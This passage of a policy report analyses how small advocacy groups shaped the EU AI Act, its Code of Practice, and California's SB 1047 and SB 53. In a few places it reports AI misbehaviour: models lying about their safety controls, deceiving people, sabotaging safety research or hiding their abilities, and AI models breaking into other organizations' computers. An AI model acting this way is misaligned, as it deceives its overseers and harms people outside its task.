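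These counts show access, which is weaker evidence of influence than a change in the text. Companies that must follow a law also have more practical questions about it than others do. Still, a nonprofit with two people in Brussels could not produce a document like Meta's.

Mistral's case complicates the objection that small organizations have too little capital to influence regulation. The company had about 18 employees when it helped to weaken a law that much larger companies had failed to stop. Its size mattered less than the support of a powerful government, which fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the White House's position mattered more than money. But Mistral had also raised €105 million and offered France the prospect of its own AI industry, and a safety nonprofit has nothing comparable to offer a finance minister.

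### What the institute asked for and what it got

The Future of Life Institute's papers of 2022 and 2023 contain 11 main requests that can be compared with the final Act.

| Request | Result | Text of the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI by default (2022) | Adopted | All providers of general-purpose models have duties |
| Give safety information to companies that build on a model (2022) | Adopted | Providers must describe the model's abilities and limits, with an exception for some open-source models |
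| Create no separate class of foundation models (2023) | Adopted | One definition covers all general-purpose models |
| Allow no escape through disclaimers about high-risk use (2023) | Adopted | The duties on models apply whatever uses the provider rules out |
| Assess misuse and new risks (2022) | Partly adopted | Only models with systemic risk |
| Register systems in an EU database (2022) | Partly adopted | Providers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |
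| Keep the developer responsible after another company adapts its system (2022) | Partly adopted | The other company becomes the provider, and the developer must usually cooperate |
| Set up an AI Office as a new agency (2023) | Partly adopted | The AI Office is a unit of the Commission |
| Meet all high-risk requirements as far as possible (2022) | Rejected | General-purpose models have separate, lighter duties |
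| Require independent assessment before release (2022 and 2023) | Rejected | Providers assess their own models |
| Check what business customers do with a model (2023) | Rejected | No such duty |

If a partial success counts as half, the institute got 6 of its 11 requests, slightly more than the one half used for s, the surviving share, in the earlier calculation of net leverage. But this tally weights every request equally, and independent assessment would have changed companies' conduct much more than a clearer definition. A tally weighted by importance would be well below one half.

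All four requests that the Act adopted in full had other supporters. ALLAI and the French presidency both wanted to cover general-purpose AI. The Council's drafts had never contained a separate class of foundation models, and Brakel and Uuk said they supported the Council on this. Parliament had removed the disclaimer clause a month before Brakel and Uuk wrote. Even Google had told the Commission in June 2022 that it would accept a duty to inform the companies that use its models.

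The wording doesn't show whether the institute influenced the definition either. The final Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however its provider brings it to market. The institute's 2023 definition is very similar. It refers to a "wide range of distinct and downstream tasks" and applies "irrespective of how it is placed on the market". But Brakel and Uuk had built that definition by combining the Council's text with Parliament's, so the negotiators could have arrived at the same words on their own.

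### Who can claim credit?

The institute's best evidence of its influence concerns Article 3. In its 2022 paper, the institute reported that Axel Voss, a member of Parliament, had included a version of its recommendation in a draft opinion for the Legal Affairs Committee. Voss may have taken the idea from the institute, or he may have already held the same view.

Someone in Voss's office would know where the draft came from. His head of office, Kai Zenner, wrote about the Act in 2023, and Gstrein and colleagues summarize his account. According to their summary, Zenner wrote that Parliament introduced its new definitions because it wanted to address risks along the whole chain from developer to user. ALLAI and the institute made the same argument, but they do not credit either group in the summary. A public statement from Voss or Zenner about the draft's origin would be stronger evidence than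 all the comparisons of wording.

ControlAI makes the boldest claim. Its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists "Defeated exemption for foundation models" among its achievements, but offers no evidence that the campaign changed any negotiator's or government's mind. Parliament had refused to accept the exemption before the campaign could have had much effect, the Commission was working on a compromise, and the experts who wrote to Berlin made the same case. ControlAI may have made it more embarrassing for governments to keep supporting the exemption, but its claim to have defeated it is not credible without more evidence.

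The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, contributed analysis, including an estimate that about ten companies would fall into the top tier under discussion in October 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory, another advocacy group, relied on that estimate, but this doesn't show that negotiators acted on it.

The release of ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation for the rules as a whole. It forced lawmakers to pay attention to general-purpose AI, and it explains why Parliament wrote much stronger duties in 2023 than anyone in the Council had proposed the previous November. But it cannot explain why the Act covered general-purpose AI at all, because the Slovenian, French and Czech drafts all came before the release.

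The case that small groups influenced the rules is therefore strongest for 2021 and 2022, when few others were paying attention. This is what one would expect from 80,000 Hours' argument about neglected subjects. But if the institute had stayed silent, ALLAI would still have made many of the same arguments. This overlap reduces the effect that can be credited to the institute more than it reduces the combined effect of the small groups.

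ChatGPT would almost certainly have forced the EU to write rules for general-purpose AI in 2023 even without the small groups. Their early work may have made a much smaller contribution by making those rules harder to block. The Council had agreed by December 2022 to regulate general-purpose AI in some form, so when France, Germany and Italy changed their minds a year later, they had to argue for taking something out of the Act. They might have won if they had only needed to stop Parliament from adding something new.

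### Writing the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must find another way to show that it complies with the Act. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) expect that to take much more work. Paul Nemitz is a former director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, so this is partly a small group's own view of the process.

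The AI Office began the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. They worked in four groups, which covered transparency and copyright, identifying and assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal risk management. Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the drafts.

Several of the experts had ties to small AI safety organizations. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit, was a vice-chair of the group on internal risk management. He had co-written the 2022 study of whether the EU's AI rules would spread abroad. Daniel Privitera, founder of a small Berlin nonprofit called the KIRA Center, was a vice-chair of the group on technical measures. That group's chair was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause.

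They served as individuals and did not represent their employers. Even so, they were more directly involved than any small group was in the Act itself, because they decided what went into the drafts. How much difference they made depends on who would have replaced them, as with the surgeon in 80,000 Hours' example. If Anderljung or Privitera had declined, the Commission would have appointed someone else, and nobody can say how different that person's drafts would have been.

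### The dispute over access

Unlike the other participants, model providers had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that 15 American companies were on the list for these workshops, nearly half of the total. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Everyone else took part through large online meetings. Participants had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves or write comments. A representative of the rights group Article 19 said participants could respond to speakers only with emojis. According to the observatory's sources, the organizers promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but did not. Civil society got a workshop of its own only after the third draft, when the organizers said they could make only minor changes.

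Many nonprofits also had only one or two staff members to follow the whole process. A person at an AI governance nonprofit told the observatory that large technology companies had more policy staff than all civil society organizations combined. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* calculates that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. That is nearly 80 times the annual lobbying spending that the Future of Life Institute reportedly declared.

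The Commission justified the separate workshops by saying that model providers were the Code's main addressees. This fits the Act, which allows the AI Office to invite all providers to help draw up a code and gives civil society, academics and other companies a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Commission included civil society although the Act did not oblige it to. There is also a practical reason for separate workshops, since only the companies know in detail how they test their models, and a voluntary code achieves little if none of them signs it.

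Google also complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the large meetings, but it mattered little because participants could not speak there and the developers had their own meetings with the chairs.

The strongest objection is to the final stage, when, according to Nemitz and Oueslati, the Commission gave a few American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft. BeBeez also reported that EU representatives presented a final draft to model providers in Brussels. The Commission's reasons justify asking companies whether a measure is workable, but not keeping the text from the other participants while the companies comment on it.

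Nemitz and Oueslati think the Commission weakened its own position by treating signatures from large companies as the measure of success, because a company could then demand changes by threatening not to sign. A civil society representative similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission would give companies "enough to get them to sign". Some groups, including Reporters Without Borders, left the process in protest. Others stayed because they feared the Code would become even weaker without them.

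### What changed, and who signed

The changes between the second and third drafts are better evidence of influence than the lists of participants. The second draft divided risks into systemic risks, which companies had to assess, and additional risks, which they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved to the additional risks, and the third draft included that change.

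The copyright rules changed in a similar way. The second draft would have made companies check the copyright status of datasets they got from others. The third asked them only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about those datasets. A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became an instruction to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Companies had lobbied hard on copyright. The nonprofit representative who described the imbalance in staff said the industry had also resisted outside evaluation, but much less fiercely.

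As with the Future of Life Institute and Article 3, the evidence here is a specific request followed by a matching change. It is stronger in this case because the request was much more detailed and no other explanation is as obvious. The Commission's wish to cut regulation and pressure from the US government may also have contributed. Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025, before the third draft appeared, that EU regulation could kill AI.

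The final Code appeared in July 2025. It requires signatories to assess four kinds of systemic risk in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- large cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

AI safety groups work on most of these subjects. The risks that rights groups cared about most, such as discrimination, got weaker treatment. The final Code requires outside evaluators to test models with systemic risk, which is part of what the institute had requested but failed to get into the Act. The Code makes exceptions, for instance when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

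American research on agency rules found that only business changed the text, but that was only partly true here. Companies won on copyright and discrimination, while the duties on catastrophic risk largely survived. One explanation is that some of the chairs were safety experts. Another is that companies cared less about these duties, since several already published similar safety procedures, whereas copyright rules threatened their use of training data. Both explanations are probably true, so the experts deserve only part of the credit.

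OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. It had announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. The Act still binds Meta, but the Commission could not enforce these duties against any company until August 2026.

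## How did small sponsors in California get from the SB 1047 veto to SB 53?

The sponsors got a law passed by giving up most of their first bill. SB 1047 would have required AI companies to take precautions against disasters and exposed them to large penalties if their models caused harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, mostly requires companies to publish how they handle the same risks. The largest companies had already promised much of this, so the sponsors mainly turned those promises into duties the state can enforce.

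### Who contributed what

Only a legislator can introduce a California bill or vote on it, and the legislator who introduces it, called its author, also negotiates changes with opponents. Sponsors therefore need an author who will try again after a defeat. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, did so for these sponsors, authoring both SB 1047 and SB 53.

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor.

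The most detailed account of who did what comes from Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047 and relied partly on anonymous sources in the campaign for it. He writes that his former girlfriend explained AI risk to a state senator, who later looked for ways to help. He also cites a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons", San Francisco gatherings where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed AI. The sponsors may therefore have contributed more to the bill's content than to the idea of having a bill.

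Alexander credits Economic Security California Action with CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for academics and others who cannot afford to train AI models. He supposes that the Center for AI Safety provided technical expertise, but he doesn't say which clauses it wrote. Encode brought in allies, and Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Alexander quotes, says it recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

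CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, is the only part of either bill that Alexander traces to a particular sponsor. It was in both SB 1047 and SB 53, so it is the clearest case of a small organization's idea becoming California law. But it isn't a safety rule, and California may never build it. SB 53 only creates a consortium to plan the cluster, and even that depends on the legislature providing money.

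### What SB 1047 would have required

An early version made companies judge a model before building it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis of the March text, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others likely to perform about as well. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would make certain disasters much easier to cause:

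- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats to public safety of similar severity

A developer that ruled these out had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. If it could not rule them out, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely.

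The certification was a weak point because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. By June, the bill no longer required it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), another staff analysis, describes a softer rule under which every covered developer would write a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of disaster. The June text also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded nearly all start-ups and universities. The committee made the bill stricter in one respect by proposing independent audits from 2028.

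The bill that reached Newsom would have required developers to write their safety protocol before training a model and to assess the model's dangers before releasing it. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a model the bill covered. A new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model.

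SB 1047 would have let the state attorney general seek a penalty if a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. For the cheapest model that the bill covered, those limits come to $10 million and $30 million. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power, they come to $100 million and $300 million. Wiener now describes SB 1047 as a liability law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

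### The campaign against the bill

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 1047 early on. OpenAI, Meta and Google joined them. Other opponents included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, and Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress. Elon Musk's xAI supported the bill. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, also advised xAI on safety, which may help explain Musk's support. Anthropic came to view the bill favorably after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions.

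The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent legislators long letters about SB 1047 that said little about its whistleblower protections. Those protections later became one of the starting points for SB 53.

The legislature passed SB 1047 despite the companies' opposition. The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. After the Assembly approved it by 49 to 15, the Senate passed the amended version by 29 to 9. Support in the Senate had fallen only slightly during a summer of intense lobbying. Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

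The companies' spending on this one bill is hard to determine. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) reports that Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in the state from July to September 2024, its highest quarterly total ever, but Google was also fighting a bill that would have made it pay news publishers. KQED's *How California Lawmakers AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports that OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring. OpenAI spent less than $140,000 on lobbying there in the whole year.

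### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before it acted, and he accepted that the state might need to act alone. But he gave three objections to SB 1047:

- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes him. Smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
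- It ignored how people used a model, so it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.
- It did not rest on enough evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

Astral Codex Ten is wrong to dismiss the argument about small models as one that nobody holds, because CalChamber and its allies made much the same argument against both bills. They may have done so for tactical reasons, since a law that also covered small developers would have had many more opponents.

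Newsom's argument about small models probably did not decide the veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which also leaves out smaller models and applies most of its duties only to the largest developers. Its duties don't depend on how people use a model either. But they are much lighter than SB 1047's, and the bill came with an expert report, so it does address his complaints about strictness and evidence.

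The bill's likely effect on business better explains the veto. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress predicted in Pluribus News that Newsom would veto the bill because he saw the technology industry as "a crown jewel of California's economy". CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom for the veto and argued that the bill would have stifled innovation.

The sponsors had won over both houses of the legislature, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Alexander suspects he had a personal motive. Conway, one of Newsom's biggest donors, gave $200,000 to the campaign against recalling him in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. There is no evidence that the donation affected the veto, and research on American politics gives little support to the idea that donations buy decisions. Conway more plausibly benefited from having access to the governor.

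### The working group and the second bill

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state develop rules for AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that SB 1047's supporters would keep working on legislation.

The small sponsors had reason to distrust the experts on the new Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had attacked SB 1047 in *Fortune*. Astral Codex Ten cites a report that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, mocked the idea that the group would lead to better regulation.

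He was too pessimistic. The group's final report, published on 17 June 2025, called for more transparency from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of harmful incidents and independent evaluation, an approach it summed up as "trust, but verify". The report did not endorse any bill, but it helped the sponsors. Li had helped to lead the group, so opponents could hardly dismiss its recommendations as the work of AI safety campaigners.

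Wiener introduced SB 53 without waiting for the report. The bill initially contained two parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. On 9 July, three weeks after the report came out, he announced amendments that would also make companies publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Encode, by then renamed Encode AI, welcomed the changes and noted that the US Senate had just dropped a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years (Encode AI, 2025).

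The timing probably mattered, because SB 53 had already passed one house when the report came out. Otherwise Wiener would have had to find another bill to amend or wait until 2026. After the veto, Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, suggested that the safety groups split the bill into smaller pieces and work separately on audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. SB 53 ended up covering whistleblower protection and transparency.

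The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill at a hearing on 16 July (*SB 53*, 2025). Its amendments required companies to undergo annual independent audits from 2030, tell the authorities about an imminent threat within 24 hours, and disclose whether they could shut down their own models. The committee also added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare start-ups.

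The committee had also proposed mandatory audits for SB 1047, so the sponsors were not alone in wanting them. The sponsors may have suggested both amendments to the committee, but the analyses contain no record of this. If the committee would have added audits anyway, the sponsors deserve less credit for getting them into either bill.

### What Wiener conceded in September

Most of the committee's stricter rules lasted only seven weeks. On 5 September, just before the end of the legislative session, Wiener amended the bill again. The committee's new analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), attributes the changes to the opposition's concerns and describes what the bill lost:

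- The independent audits disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- A company no longer had to report the theft of a frontier model unless it caused death or injury.
- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covered. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.
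- Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They would send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence.
- Cities and counties could no longer make their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

Losing the audits matters because the working group had stressed independent evaluation. Without them, the state must rely largely on what companies and their employees tell it. The July text had also required companies to disclose how much access outside testers had, whether the testers were independent and what limits applied to publishing their findings. The September text requires companies to disclose only the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company could give a tester two days with a model, forbid the tester to publish anything and still truthfully report that a third party had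 been involved.

The change to whistleblower protection affects the same testers. Many small safety organizations test models as outside contractors, so their staff are among the people most likely to find a serious problem, but SB 53 doesn't protect them if they report one.

The new definition of an incident leaves another gap. If a foreign spy agency copied a company's best model, the company would not have to tell the state until the theft injured or killed someone, when it would be too late for the state to prepare.

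Two of the changes, however, made the bill stricter. The July version defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The September version lowered the number of people to 50. It also explicitly required companies to comply with their published safety frameworks, while the July version required them to write, implement and publish one.

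The trade groups CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the concessions but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further. They called the $1 million penalty excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation. They also argued that SB 53 should cover small developers of dangerous models, and quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on a company's size.

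Wiener may have been negotiating mainly with Newsom. In KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, he thanks the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". After the veto, he had good reason to make sure Newsom would sign the bill, even if some opponents remained unhappy.

### How much of SB 1047 survived

The table compares SB 1047's main provisions with the final version of SB 53. The incident-reporting deadline for SB 1047 comes from its June 2024 text.

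| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one before training, with a redacted version for the public | Publish one and follow it |
| Risk assessment | Assess each model before release and add reasonable safeguards | Publish summaries of the assessments that the company's own plan calls for |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
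| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down a model | No such duty |
| Audits | Independent audits of compliance | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Protection for employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Liability for harm | Penalties of up to 10 percent of computing costs, or 30 percent for repeat offenses | No new liability for harm, but fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's rules |
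| Computing clusters | Operators must check large customers | No such duty |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| CalCompute | Consortium to plan it | Consortium to plan it |

SB 53 kept one of the 11 provisions intact, weakened four and dropped six. If each weakened provision counts as half, it kept the equivalent of 3 of 11, or about 27 percent. By the same scoring, the Future of Life Institute got 6 of its 11 requests in Brussels.

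In the earlier illustration, half of a group's provisions survived, and its expected gain was 5 percent of what it wanted. If 27 percent survive instead, the expected gain falls to 2.7 percent.

The 27 percent figure overstates how much of SB 1047 survived in SB 53. The only provision to survive intact was CalCompute, which does not restrict any company. The lost provisions include the ban on dangerous releases, the audits and the liability for harm, which would have put the most pressure on companies to be careful. But the figure also leaves out what SB 53 added. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, describes one requirement as the first of its kind in the world. A company must report when routine testing shows that a model has lied about how well its safety controls work, if the lie materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

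### What each side spent

The companies had far more money than the sponsors, although the available figures cover all state issues, not just SB 53. Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Google spent more than $3.5 million, Andreessen Horowitz about $300,000 and OpenAI more than $155,000. *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that favors regulation, reports that the trade groups TechNet and the Chamber of Progress also spent about $200,000 each in the first half of the year.

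CalMatters does not give spending or staff figures for SB 53's sponsors. The closest comparison is TechEquity, a nonprofit that supported the bill and spent nearly $200,000 on state issues. Meta spent about 23 times as much, and Anthropic, which also supported SB 53, spent more than $200,000.

CalMatters also reports on donations that companies make to nonprofits at an official's request, which California calls behested payments. Meta made 34 in 2025, worth about $1.2 million, at the request of Newsom and legislators. Newsom's spokesperson said such payments did not influence any state decision. Google made one payment, of $10,000, at Wiener's request in the month before he expanded SB 53, and he still added the transparency rules.

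In 2024, OpenAI spent less on lobbying than TechEquity did a year later, but SB 1047 still failed. OpenAI could rely on trade groups, larger companies and investors who knew the governor, so its own lobbying budget is a poor measure of its side's strength.

### A first law, or a list of old promises?

Supporters of SB 53 present it as the first American law to require AI companies to be open about their plans for preventing catastrophes. On a less generous reading, the sponsors got only what the companies had already promised to do.

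The sponsors supplied much of the evidence for this less generous reading. Encode AI wrote in July 2025 that the bill "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Wiener's office described it in nearly the same way. Anthropic told the Assembly that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. All of them wanted SB 53 to pass, so they had an incentive to make it sound familiar and easy to comply with.

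The trade groups' complaints are a better guide to what was new, since companies rarely fight a duty they already fulfill. The groups objected to quarterly summaries of the risks of models used internally, a special whistleblower rule for AI, and a fixed deadline for reporting incidents. These requirements were probably new, at least for some companies. The groups made no similar complaint about the basic requirement to publish a safety plan.

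In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also pointed out that SB 1047's risk assessments resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. OpenAI, Meta and Google still opposed the bill, which suggests that they objected less to the precautions than to what the state could do if the precautions failed. The most valuable part of a law that copies companies' promises is therefore its power to enforce them. The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 weakened that power by cutting the maximum penalty and removing the audits.

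SB 53 also lets companies choose their own safety commitments. It sets no standard for a safety framework and only requires a company to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A company can later weaken its rules as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days, so the law mostly stops companies from breaking their rules in secret.

This still has some value. In its letter to the Assembly committee, Anthropic warned that, without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. A company that gives in to this pressure must now announce it, and employees, customers and legislators can object. Mandatory incident reports could also give the state evidence for stricter rules later.

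The less generous reading is therefore mostly right about the safety plans, but it leaves out the duties that the trade groups resisted. SB 53's supporters can fairly call it the first law of its kind, though Congress could still override it.

### Who deserves the credit?

Wiener was probably the hardest person to replace. He spent two years on the subject, risked a fight with some of the most powerful companies in his city and started again after the veto. Other legislators were interested in AI, including Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that added the audits. But her major AI bill in 2024 dealt with discrimination, so she might not have taken up catastrophic risk if Wiener had dropped it.

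The working group gave Newsom a way to support regulation without admitting that the veto had been a mistake. When announcing the signing, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) stressed that SB 53 built on the report he had commissioned. The United States Studies Centre concludes that the report clearly shaped the bill's rules on transparency and whistleblowers.

But the final bill dropped the independent evaluation that the working group had favored in its report, and used the kind of company-size threshold the group had warned against. Politicians adopted the recommendations that could get enough support.

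Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, but its support came late. In its letter, it praised the confidential reports on models used internally, which replaced public reports in the September amendments, so it seems to have endorsed the bill only once it knew about the concessions. It had done much the same with SB 1047, which was vetoed anyway. Its endorsement made it harder to claim that no frontier company could accept SB 53. But Anthropic already followed most of the rules, so it gave up little by supporting them and stood to gain if its competitors had to follow them too.

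Anthropic may have had more influence in private. Jack Clark, one of its founders, said it had worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table". This might explain why other companies opposed SB 53 less fiercely than SB 1047, but the concessions are an equally good explanation. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* lists Meta and OpenAI among the most vocal opponents before the signing, and OpenAI warned Newsom about overlapping state, federal and international rules. Meta called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it, but praising a law it could no longer stop carried little risk for the company.

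The sponsors' largest contribution to SB 53 was probably SB 1047. Newsom responded to that bill by creating the working group to supply the evidence he said the bill lacked. He might have commissioned a similar report anyway, since he had ordered state agencies to study the risks of AI in 2023. But without a bill to sign or veto, he would have had much less reason to ask specifically for rules on frontier models, and SB 53 would probably not have become law in 2025.

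The sponsors share that credit with Wiener, who may have wanted a bill before they helped him write one. The campaign for SB 1047 involved everything from technical drafting to recruiting actors, and a senator's office could not have done all of it alone. If one of the three sponsors had stayed away, the other two might have done its work, but the bill would have been much less likely to reach Newsom's desk if all three had stayed away.

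## Have the laws changed what the largest AI companies do?

The laws have changed what companies must disclose more than how carefully they build AI. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to keep safety promises that most of them had already made, and it has added some confidential reports and protections for employees. The biggest changes in safety practice came in August and September, after AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers. SB 53 did not require those changes, and according to a state official, it did not require OpenAI to report its break-in either.

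### Old promises and new duties

The largest developers wrote *frontier frameworks*, documents on how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, before any law required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. Most also published a safety report with each major model, but nothing stopped them from delaying or skipping one. In 2025, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people could use the model, and xAI launched Grok 4 without a report.

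| Practice | Before SB 53 | What SB 53 requires | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier framework | Voluntary but common | Publish one and follow it | Fines for breaking it |
| Report on a new model | Usual, but sometimes late or missing | Publish one at release | Required contents |
| Risks of models used internally | Companies chose what to disclose | Send the state a summary every three months | Almost all of it |
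| Incident reports | No specific duty to tell the state | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | A duty for a few kinds of incident |
| Whistleblower channel | Varied by company | Let employees report anonymously | Monthly updates and stronger legal protection |

Some of the information required in a model report is routine, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way for users to contact the developer (Goodwin, 2025). The largest developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, which are more useful to anyone trying to judge a model's safety.

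The whistleblower rules probably added more. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a company must give an employee who raises a concern monthly updates on its response. If the employee presents evidence of retaliation, the company must prove it had another reason for its actions. Employees can also sue the company themselves, as Latham & Watkins note, so this part of the law does not depend on a state official deciding to act.

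The newest duties are also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the quarterly summaries and incident reports are confidential. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized summaries of incidents, but only from 1 January 2027 (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). Even then, it must leave out trade secrets and anything that could endanger public safety or a developer's cybersecurity. So companies could have become much more open with the state in 2026 without the public knowing.

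In the formula for net leverage, *e* should count only the conduct that a law caused. The earlier estimate of a 2.7 percent expected gain from SB 53 assumed that companies changed their behavior on half of the surviving provisions. If they did so on only a quarter, the gain falls to about 1.4 percent. A quarter is a guess, but it fits the table better than half.

### The first alleged violation

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

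OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it did not think this model could do. It admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous".

A company that writes its own rules is also the first to interpret them. SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about compliance, but a late amendment exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to the California State Assembly. OpenAI could use that exemption to defend its interpretation. The exemption would help less against a charge that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework, which is a separate violation under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, with a fine of up to $1 million.

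The Midas Project could not test either argument in court, because only the attorney general can sue over these violations. He has announced no case over GPT-5.3-Codex. Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports that the state's Department of Justice asked for $4.3 million to carry out its new duties, more than it could recover from four maximum fines.

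SB 53 still made the Midas Project's complaint more serious. In 2026 the group could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, when a year earlier it could have accused the company only of breaking a promise. OpenAI had to defend its reading of one clause in public. This is a gain for a small organization, though a modest one if the attorney general never takes up such complaints.

### A break-in that the law did not cover

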